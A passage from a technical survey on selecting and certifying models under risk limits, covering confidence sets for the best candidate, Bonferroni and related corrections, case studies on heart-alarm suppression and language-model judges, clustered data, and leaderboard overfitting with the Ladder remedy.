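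In the running example with ρ = 0.9, suppose that exactly one rival is better than candidate r. Lei's test on all 2,000 examples drops r at least half the time if the gap in risk is about 0.0106. The split test needs a gap of only 0.0070, despite using half the data, provided that selection on the other half finds the right rival. It often won't if hundreds of candidates are nearly as good. Kim and Ramdas prove that the smallest gap their test can detect grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of such candidates, and that no valid test can improve on this rate.

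### When two candidates are almost identical

Pairing helps by removing variance, but the theory behind these tests can fail when almost no variance is left. A normal approximation needs a reasonable number of examples on which the two predictors' losses differ. Neighbouring thresholds on the running grid differ on about one example in 5,500, so they have identical losses on most calibration sets of 2,000.

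The methods' guarantees differ in how much correlation they allow. Lei's guarantee for the weighted-average approach requires the eigenvalues of the losses' covariance matrix to stay above a fixed positive number, which rules out duplicates and, in the limit, near-copies. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla note that highly correlated models can violate this condition in practice. Neither their result nor Kim and Ramdas's requires it. For normally distributed losses, the correlation can approach 1 at any rate.

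0-1 losses are not normal, and for them the condition used by Kim and Ramdas amounts to requiring that the expected number of examples on which two candidates differ, nd, be large. A half-sample of 1,000 examples contains about 18 such examples at d = 1.8%, but only about 0.2 for neighbouring thresholds, where the theorem gives no guarantee. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla point out that a tiny variance can even help if the gap between two candidates is large compared with the noise. But for 0-1 losses the gap can't exceed the disagreement rate, so this can't happen when almost no examples differ.

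If the two candidates' losses differ on three examples and r is wrong on all three, the paired statistic is about √3 = 1.73, and the approximate test drops r at the 5% level. If the candidates were equally good, r would be wrong on all three one time in eight. Over many calibration sets the error rate still stays close to 5%, because the test can't drop a candidate when only one or two examples differ.

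The team can also use McNemar's exact test. If two candidates are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that erred on an example where their losses differ, so the team can compare the split with fair coin flips. The test needs at least five such examples to reject at the 5% level. For 0-1 losses, near-copies therefore reduce the test's power more than they threaten its validity, so they all stay in the set.

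Losses that take intermediate values are more dangerous. Suppose r's loss is 0.001 higher than its rival's on 999 examples in 1,000 and 0.999 lower on the remaining one, so their risks are equal. About 37% of samples of 1,000 don't contain the rare example. In those samples the estimated variance of the difference is zero, so a paired normal test drops r with apparent certainty.

Cross-validation has a further problem because it retrains the models on each fold. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) compared two lasso regressions with slightly different penalties, √n and √n + 1, on data with ten features, four of which mattered, and up to 100,000 observations. Standard cross-validation intervals were accurate for either model alone but covered the difference between them far less often than they should. The interval's width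 reflects the noise in the test examples, which nearly cancels between such similar models. The noise from retraining shrinks more slowly as the data grow and comes to dominate, so more data don't solve the problem.

This doesn't happen with every algorithm. In their simulations, comparisons of ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting any to zero, met the stability condition that the intervals need. The problem also doesn't arise when the team fixes the grid before calibration, since nothing is retrained.

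As a fallback, Bayle and colleagues combine separate intervals for the two models, each with half the failure probability. The combined interval is valid whenever the separate ones are, but it loses the benefit of pairing. For the two fixed candidates in the running example, the interval for the difference would be ±0.030 instead of ±0.006.

### How the methods compare

Kim and Ramdas simulated 100 candidates with 1,000 normally distributed observations each. One candidate had a mean loss of 0 and the others 0.1, all with variance 1. Neighbouring candidates had correlation ρ, and the correlation fell with distance. The table shows how often each method, at the 5% level, dropped a candidate next to the best one. The paired Bonferroni row is a normal approximation that counts only the comparison with the best candidate, and the other rows are simulation results.

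| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, as simulated | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Bonferroni on paired differences (calculated) | 15% | 34% | 96% |
| Model confidence set | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Bootstrap of pairwise differences | 23% | 46% | 98% |
| Weighted average, Zhang and colleagues | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| Split test, Kim and Ramdas | 23% | 45% | 93% |
| Split test, averaged over 10 splits | 31% | 59% | 99% |

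The simulated figures for Bonferroni are very poor at high correlation, and they match t-tests that treat each pair of candidates as independent. With paired tests, plain Bonferroni would do about as well as the newer methods at ρ = 0.8, so most of the difference there comes from pairing. The newer methods have a clearer advantage at moderate correlation.

The model confidence set is meant to keep all the tied winners, which is harder than what the other methods do. It was also slow, taking over ten minutes on one dataset with its default settings, while a single split test took about a hundredth of a second. In another setting, the weighted-average method dropped a true winner about 7% of the time, above its 5% target. In a separate experiment, its excess error did not shrink as the sample grew.

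Kim and Ramdas also used data from two student classification contests. The 2023 contest had 44 models and 183 test examples, and the 2024 contest had 39 models and 1,236 examples. Their 95% sets, averaged over 50 splits, contained about 17 models in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The weighted-average method kept about 33 and 25, and the model confidence set kept 43 and 37. Even the smallest sets excluded only about 60% of the models in 2023 and half in 2024.

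### A set for the best is not a certificate

All these methods compare candidates only with one another. If every candidate on the grid has a risk above 0.10, the set still contains the best of them with probability 1 − δ, even though every member exceeds the limit. A team that deploys a member of the set therefore needs a separate certificate for it.

*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) looks for the best candidate among those that meet given constraints. It starts from lower and upper bounds that hold for all candidates at once. A candidate stays in the confidence set if its lower bound doesn't rule out that it meets the constraints and no candidate that certainly meets them scores better on the objective.

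For example, suppose a team wants the cheapest candidate with a risk of at most 0.10. Candidate A costs 1 and has a risk between 0.09 and 0.13, B costs 2 and has a risk between 0.07 and 0.098, and C costs 3 and has a risk between 0.05 and 0.08. The set contains A, which may be acceptable, and B, which is the best choice if A is not. It excludes C because B is acceptable and cheaper. Only B and C are certified, so the team should deploy B and could collect more data on A.

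Kim and Ramdas suggest screening candidates with a confidence set. The team finds the set on one half of the data, then computes Bonferroni bounds on the other half for its members only. Kim and Ramdas use these bounds to bound the lowest risk on the grid, but the upper bounds can also certify individual survivors. In the running example, if 20 candidates survive, the margin is 3.97 full-sample standard errors, slightly more than the 3.89 that Bonferroni needs for all thousand candidates on the full data. The screen helps only if 16 or fewer survive, which is unlikely on a grid of near-copies because the data cannot separate the best candidate from its neighbours.

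## What the corrections cost in two studies, and how certificates fail

Two studies from 2026 used real data to measure what is lost by applying a correction. Syed and Yasaei, whose grid of 885 threshold pairs for intensive-care alarms was described earlier, applied Bonferroni throughout. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calibrates language models that grade other models' answers. Its main results use uncorrected selection, and the correction appears in an appendix.

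### Silencing false heart alarms

The alarms warn of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Syed and Yasaei used a benchmark of 5,037 alarms from three US hospitals, and experts judged only 28.6% of the alarms genuine. The system suppresses an alarm, keeps it or leaves it for human review. The risk to certify is the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine. Syed and Yasaei computed an exact binomial upper bound on this risk for each candidate, at level 0.05/885. They then chose the candidate that suppressed the most false alarms among those whose bound was within the limit.

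The experiment was run 15 times, with three random seeds for each of five divisions of the data. Each run had about 1,555 calibration alarms, split into two roughly equal parts. With a 5% limit and all the calibration alarms pooled, the full grid certified a policy in 11 of the 15 runs and suppressed 37.7% of false alarms on average, counting failed runs as zero. A grid of 59 probability thresholds that ignored the reliability score certified a policy in 14 runs and suppressed 57.3%.

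They also ran a stricter version, held-out calibration, which selects a candidate on one part and confirms it on the other. The table gives the held-out results for several grids. For the last row, they chose the grid separately in each run, using only the selection part.

| Grid (probability × reliability thresholds) | Candidates | Runs certified, 5% limit | False alarms suppressed, 5% limit | Runs certified, 10% limit |
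|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 8 | 6 of 15 | 16.9% | 10 of 15 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0 | 0% | 7 |
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 7 | 21.4% | 12 |
| 12 × 3 | 36 | 3 | 10.0% | 12 |
| 59 × 1 | 59 | 6 | 19.9% | 12 |
| 59 × 15 | 885 | 1 | 3.9% | 12 |
| Chosen on the selection part | 3 to 59 | 8 | 28.7% | 10 |

Syed and Yasaei conclude that a fine grid can require too large a correction to certify anything, and that a team should limit the number of candidates. The advice is reasonable, but the jump from 1 run to 8 overstates the effect of the correction because of where the correction enters the calculation.

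The held-out calibration procedure first tests every candidate on the selection part, at 0.05 divided by the grid size, and chooses the best one that passes. It then tests that candidate once, unchanged, on the certification part at the full 0.05. The certificate depends only on this second test, so the guarantee requires no correction in the first, and grid size affects the result only through that first step. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies Bonferroni when the calibration errors are used to choose the threshold and omits it when only development data are used.

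When they chose the grid on the selection part, the screening step caused every failure. In 7 runs no candidate from any grid passed the screen, and in the other 8 the chosen candidate also passed the final test. A looser screen would have sent more candidates to the final test, although some would have failed there. Choosing by observed risk alone would be too loose, because when they did that on the pooled data, even the uncorrected bound exceeded the limit in most runs.

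The table also mixes the effects of grid size and threshold type. Grids of 8, 30 and 59 candidates with only probability thresholds certified 6, 7 and 6 runs, so grid size made almost no difference. The large drop came with the reliability thresholds. The grid with 9 candidates certified no runs, while the one with 8 certified 6, and correcting for one more candidate cannot explain that difference. Syed and Yasaei found that the reliability score did not improve suppression in any comparison on clean data. All 15 runs draw on the same alarms, so a difference of one or two runs means little.

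The exact test shows why the number of probability thresholds matters little. Suppose a candidate suppresses 300 alarms. At a 5% limit, a single test at level 0.05 allows up to 8 genuine alarms among them. Correcting for 8 candidates lowers this to 5, correcting for 30 or 59 lowers it to 4, and correcting for 885 lowers it to 2.

Syed and Yasaei devised the rule for choosing the grid after seeing the full grid do badly, and they call the finding exploratory. To check that the rule didn't use held-out data, they shuffled the labels of the certification part, and every chosen grid stayed the same. Shuffling the selection labels changed 7 of the 15 grids. At the 10% limit, the rule did worse than simply using 30 or 59 thresholds. Pooled Bonferroni was valid from the start and certified more runs than any held-out method, because it used all the calibration data for the test.

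### Why the fixed order stopped, and what uncorrected selection did

Syed and Yasaei rejected fixed-sequence testing because it stopped immediately. Across 18 runs, including three further runs on the benchmark's official data split, the smallest of the 59 thresholds suppressed no alarms in 15. With no suppressed alarms, the upper bound on the risk is 100% at any level, so a sequence that starts with that threshold must fail its first test. An earlier version of their system used this order and certified nothing in 45 attempts.

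The thresholds that passed at the corrected level formed a block in the middle of the grid. In the 17 runs where any passed, the block began at the smallest threshold only once, in a run where that threshold already suppressed 915 alarms. The failure therefore comes from the starting point. At a 5% limit, a candidate needs at least 59 suppressed alarms to pass even if none of them is genuine, and the study did not try starting from a threshold that suppresses that many.

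*I-CALM* (2026), which sets abstention thresholds for language models, fixes several starting points in advance for the same reason. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) certify when a medical question-answering system may answer. They kept Bonferroni for a related reason, which is that one wrong answer among the few highest-scoring questions would end the sequence. Their grid has 20 thresholds in each of two groups of questions, so each test uses a level of 0.05/40.

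To test whether the correction was necessary, Syed and Yasaei compared several selection rules on the 59 thresholds using pooled calibration data, then measured the risk on separate evaluation alarms.

| Selection rule, 5% limit | Runs with a policy | Runs above 5% on evaluation data | False alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed risk within the limit | 15 of 15 | 10 | 82.8% |
| Exact bound, no correction | 14 of 15 | 3 | 71.7% |
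| Exact bound with Bonferroni | 14 of 15 | 0 | 57.3% |

Ignoring sampling error exceeded the 5% limit in two thirds of runs, and using an exact bound without a correction exceeded it in 3 of 14. A policy with a true risk just under 5% will often show slightly more than 5% on a few hundred suppressed alarms, so those 3 runs don't measure the failure probability. Bonferroni's 0 of 14 is also weak evidence, because even if the runs were independent, a procedure that failed 19% of the time would have about a 5% chance of no failures in 14 runs. On the official split, with a stronger model and slightly more calibration data, every rule stayed within the limit.

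### Whether Bonferroni's crudeness is to blame

The correction reduced suppression by about 14 percentage points in that comparison. Syed and Yasaei argue that Bonferroni's crudeness does not explain the loss, because Holm's method barely helped. Over 432 combinations of run and setting, it never changed whether anything was certified, and it raised suppression by at most 0.87 percentage points.

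This comparison can't support the claim, because Holm certifies at least one candidate exactly when Bonferroni does, no matter how much of the correction is unnecessary. Testing the claim would require comparing Bonferroni with a method that uses the table of losses, such as the multiplier bootstrap, and the study did not include one. Neighbouring thresholds suppress nearly the same alarms, so some of the correction is probably unnecessary. If the 885 candidates needed only the correction for 10 independent tests, a candidate that suppresses 300 alarms could be certified with up to 5 genuine alarms among them, instead of 2.

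*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) studies the related problem of checking whether a model's stated uncertainty is right at many confidence levels. Testing each level separately with a Bonferroni correction has less power than testing all the levels jointly, because results at adjacent levels are almost perfectly correlated. The paper repeats the misconception, discussed earlier, that Bonferroni assumes independence, but the comparison of power doesn't depend on it.

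### What the alarm certificate leaves out

The certificate limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. Clinicians would also want to know what share of all genuine alarms the system silences, which can be much larger. With the full grid and a 5% limit, the system silenced 105 of the 4,323 genuine alarms in the evaluations, or 2.4%. With a 10% limit, it silenced 690, or 16%.

The certificate also does not hold for every kind of patient. About 6% of alarms came without a usable pulse signal. Among these, 16 of 213 suppressed alarms were genuine (7.5%), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9%) when all signals were present. Certifying each group separately need not multiply the number of hypotheses, although Syed and Yasaei say it would. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of a safety check in surgery, keeps the number of candidates the same by using the largest p-value across groups,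 the method described earlier for several risks. The obstacle is the amount of data. A calibration set of 1,555 alarms would contain about 90 without a usable pulse signal, and the policy would suppress perhaps two dozen of them, but certification needs at least 59 suppressed alarms.

### Language models as judges

Badshah and colleagues studied when to trust a language model's verdict on whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The model first judges the answer without searching the web. If its uncertainty score is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If the new score is above a second threshold, it abstains. The risk is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong.

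The study used 2,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and split them at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The candidate thresholds were the judge's uncertainty scores on the calibration questions, which gave up to a million pairs. For each pair, the study computed an exact bound at the uncorrected level of 0.05, then chose the pair that accepted the most verdicts within the limit. The appendix repeats the analysis with 0.05 divided by the number of pairs.

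The table shows the share of questions on which the system gave a verdict, for one model that served as both answerer and judge. Each cell gives the uncorrected figure, then the Bonferroni figure.

| Risk limit | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
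| 20% | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |

The correction hurts most when the judge's error rate is close to the limit. With a million pairs, the critical value is 5.33 standard errors instead of 1.645. If the system accepts 740 of 1,000 calibration verdicts and the limit is 20%, the uncorrected test allows about 130 errors (17.6%) and the corrected test allows just over 90 (about 12%). At a limit of 10%, the corrected test needs at least 160 accepted verdicts, even if none of them are wrong.

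Badshah and colleagues rightly call the corrected bound "very loose", because neighbouring pairs of thresholds accept almost the same questions. They also write that the best valid coverage lies much closer to the uncorrected figures, but they did not compute it, and the uncorrected test is too lenient. By the formula given earlier, an uncorrected 5% test has about a 27% chance of issuing a false certificate for a fine grid of thresholds on one score, if all the risks are at the limit. Real risks vary along the grid, which lowers that chance, while a second threshold raises it. A max-statistic correction simulated from their table of losses would have given a coverage figure between the corrected and uncorrected ones, with at least an approximate guarantee.

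### What good observed behaviour establishes

Badshah and colleagues defend uncorrected selection mainly by pointing to its results. In all 32 combinations of answerer, judge and benchmark, the average share of wrong verdicts on the test halves was at or below the limit.

This kind of guarantee limits how often the chosen rule's risk exceeds α, so an average risk can't confirm it. For example, with a limit of 20%, one judge had an average test error of 18% on NQ-Open. The reported spreads across splits are 1 to 2 percentage points, so if the errors were roughly normal, between 2% and 16% of the splits would have exceeded the limit. The actual share isn't reported. Cases where the system accepted every verdict don't test the method, because the limit wasn't binding.

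*GoCo* (2026), a study of predicted gene functions, shows why the number of splits above the limit would have been informative. A certified rule has an error rate of at most α on the calibration half, so if its error rate over the whole pool of questions exceeds α, its error rate on the test half must also exceed α. The share of splits with a test error above α is therefore at least the share in which the certified rule exceeds α on the whole pool. It can be larger, because a rule that stays within α on the whole pool can still exceed it on the test half.

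Wang and colleagues do report this count, which was 0 of 50 splits for every corrected method. But all the splits reuse one pool, so the count doesn't show how the procedure would behave on a new sample from the same source.

*Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) also scans many thresholds with uncorrected bounds, but it presents the bound as a calibration protocol and claims no guarantee over the whole search. A team that selects with uncorrected bounds can make the same limited claim. To get a real certificate, it can split the data in half in advance, select a rule on one half, and test that rule once on the other.

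### Fixing the grid before the data

The union bound covers the candidates on a list that doesn't depend on the calibration labels. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers that can abstain, sets its thresholds at 21 evenly spaced quantiles of the scores on a separate dataset. It counts every combination of scoring method, threshold and calibration-set size as a separate test, even though the smaller calibration sets are subsets of the largest. Counting each size is correct because a team that tries 250, then 500, then 1,000 examples and reports whichever works has had three chances to pass.

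The binomial test assumes that every accepted example is a random draw from the cases the rule would accept. When a threshold is set at a calibration score, the example with that score is not a random draw, because its score always equals the threshold. Wang and colleagues therefore place thresholds at fixed quantiles of the calibration scores and count only the examples strictly above each one. They prove that, given the threshold, those examples are independent draws from the accepted population, so the ordinary binomial p-value remains valid.

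Badshah and colleagues noticed that both their threshold pairs and the number of pairs depend on the data, and they propose dividing δ by the square of the number of calibration examples. That accounts for the number of pairs, but their test still includes the examples that set the thresholds. Once two examples have set a pair's thresholds, the pair is fixed relative to the remaining examples, so the team can leave those two out of the counts. With hundreds of accepted verdicts, leaving them out changes almost nothing.

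### Dependent examples

The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between candidates, but it can't fix p-values that are wrong because the examples depend on one another. Even a small correlation between examples can make the p-values badly wrong.

If the 2,000 calibration examples in the running example are 50 alarms from each of 40 patients, and the losses of two alarms from the same patient have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of a candidate's error rate is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times larger than for independent examples. Its standard error is 1.86 times larger. A single candidate at the limit passes about 19% of the time instead of 5%. The relative error is larger at stricter levels. At the Bonferroni level for a thousand candidates, the chance of passing rises from 0.00005 to about 0.018, more than 300 times the intended value.

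*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) works out the extreme case, in which all examples in a cluster are copies and the calibration set behaves as if it had one example per cluster. Repeated answers to the same question are another common source of dependence. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for the finding that accounting for such repeats can more than triple the standard error.

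The alarm data have this problem in a mild form, with about 2.2 alarms per recording. Even if the alarms in each recording were copies of one another, the standard error would be only about 1.5 times larger, assuming every recording had the same number of alarms. Syed and Yasaei resampled whole recordings 2,000 times, and this changed none of their decisions. They caution that this proves little. At a level of 0.05/885, only 0.11 of the 2,000 resamples would be expected in the tail, which is too few to measure it. If no suppressed alarm was genuine, every resample has a risk of zero. The data don't identify patients, so Syed and Yasaei could not account for several recordings coming from one person.

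A team that knows the clusters can draw one bootstrap weight per cluster, as described earlier. For an exact test, it can keep only one randomly chosen example from each cluster. This discards data and changes the target from the error rate on an average alarm to the error rate on an average recording.

### Simulating with known risks

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure many times on data where the true risks are known, so that any false certificate can be identified. The team can treat a table of losses from development data as the population, so each candidate's true risk is its average loss in that table.

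1. Set α so that several candidates have risks slightly above it. If every candidate is far from the limit, any procedure will look safe.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement, or whole clusters if the examples are clustered.
3. Run the entire procedure on the drawn rows, including any screening and the final choice, and record whether it certified a candidate with a risk above α.
4. Repeat many times and compare the share of false certificates with δ.

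With 1,000 repetitions and a true failure probability of 5%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Fifty repetitions are too few, because even if all were independent and none failed, the failure probability could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. The check depends on how well the table represents future data. It can't detect a change in the population, but it does detect mistakes in the code and approximations that break down at small samples.

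### Candidates designed after seeing the results

When all of a team's candidates fail, the team will often study the errors, build a better model and test it on the same calibration set. The new model wasn't on the grid, and the team designed it using the examples it is tested on. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this dependence between the model and the holdout data invalidates the classical bounds.

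*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad the effect can be by describing an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants see how their predictions score on hidden labels. The attacker submits k random sets of yes-or-no predictions, keeps those that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The apparent error rate falls below 50% by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where n is the number of hidden labels. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, a rough calculation gives an apparent error of about 39%, although the true error is still 50%. For 1,000 predictors fixed in advance with the same true error, the union bound shows that an apparent error below 46.5% is unlikely.

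Their remedy, the Ladder, reveals less information. The organiser compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, bases this on a "leaderboard principle" that a researcher cares only whether a model beats the previous best.

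The proof takes a union bound over every model the researcher might reach, as in the earlier result on model similarity. There are comparatively few such models because the published score can improve only about 1/η times. The error of the published best score is then at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, however the researcher chooses the k models. A randomised version in *Climbing a shaky ladder* improves the dependence on n to $1/n^{0.4}$. Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed margin, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. They found that it resisted their attack and, on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, produced nearly the same rankings as the usual leaderboard.

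The Ladder keeps a leaderboard reliable, but its guarantee is too weak for certification at this scale. With n = 2,000, 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, the theorem's explicit bound on the error is about 0.28 at the best choice of η, which is too large to certify a risk limit of 0.10.

The same reasoning gives a more practical rule when the team learns only whether each candidate passes or fails on the calibration set, and stops at the first pass. Each candidate is tested only if all earlier ones failed, so the second is whatever the team would build after one failure, the third whatever it would build after two, and so on. The calibration data doesn't affect the candidates in any other way, so they form a fixed list. If the team allows itself five attempts, it can test each at δ/5. Once someone looks at the error counts or the individual mistakes, the rule no longer holds and the team needs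 new calibration examples.
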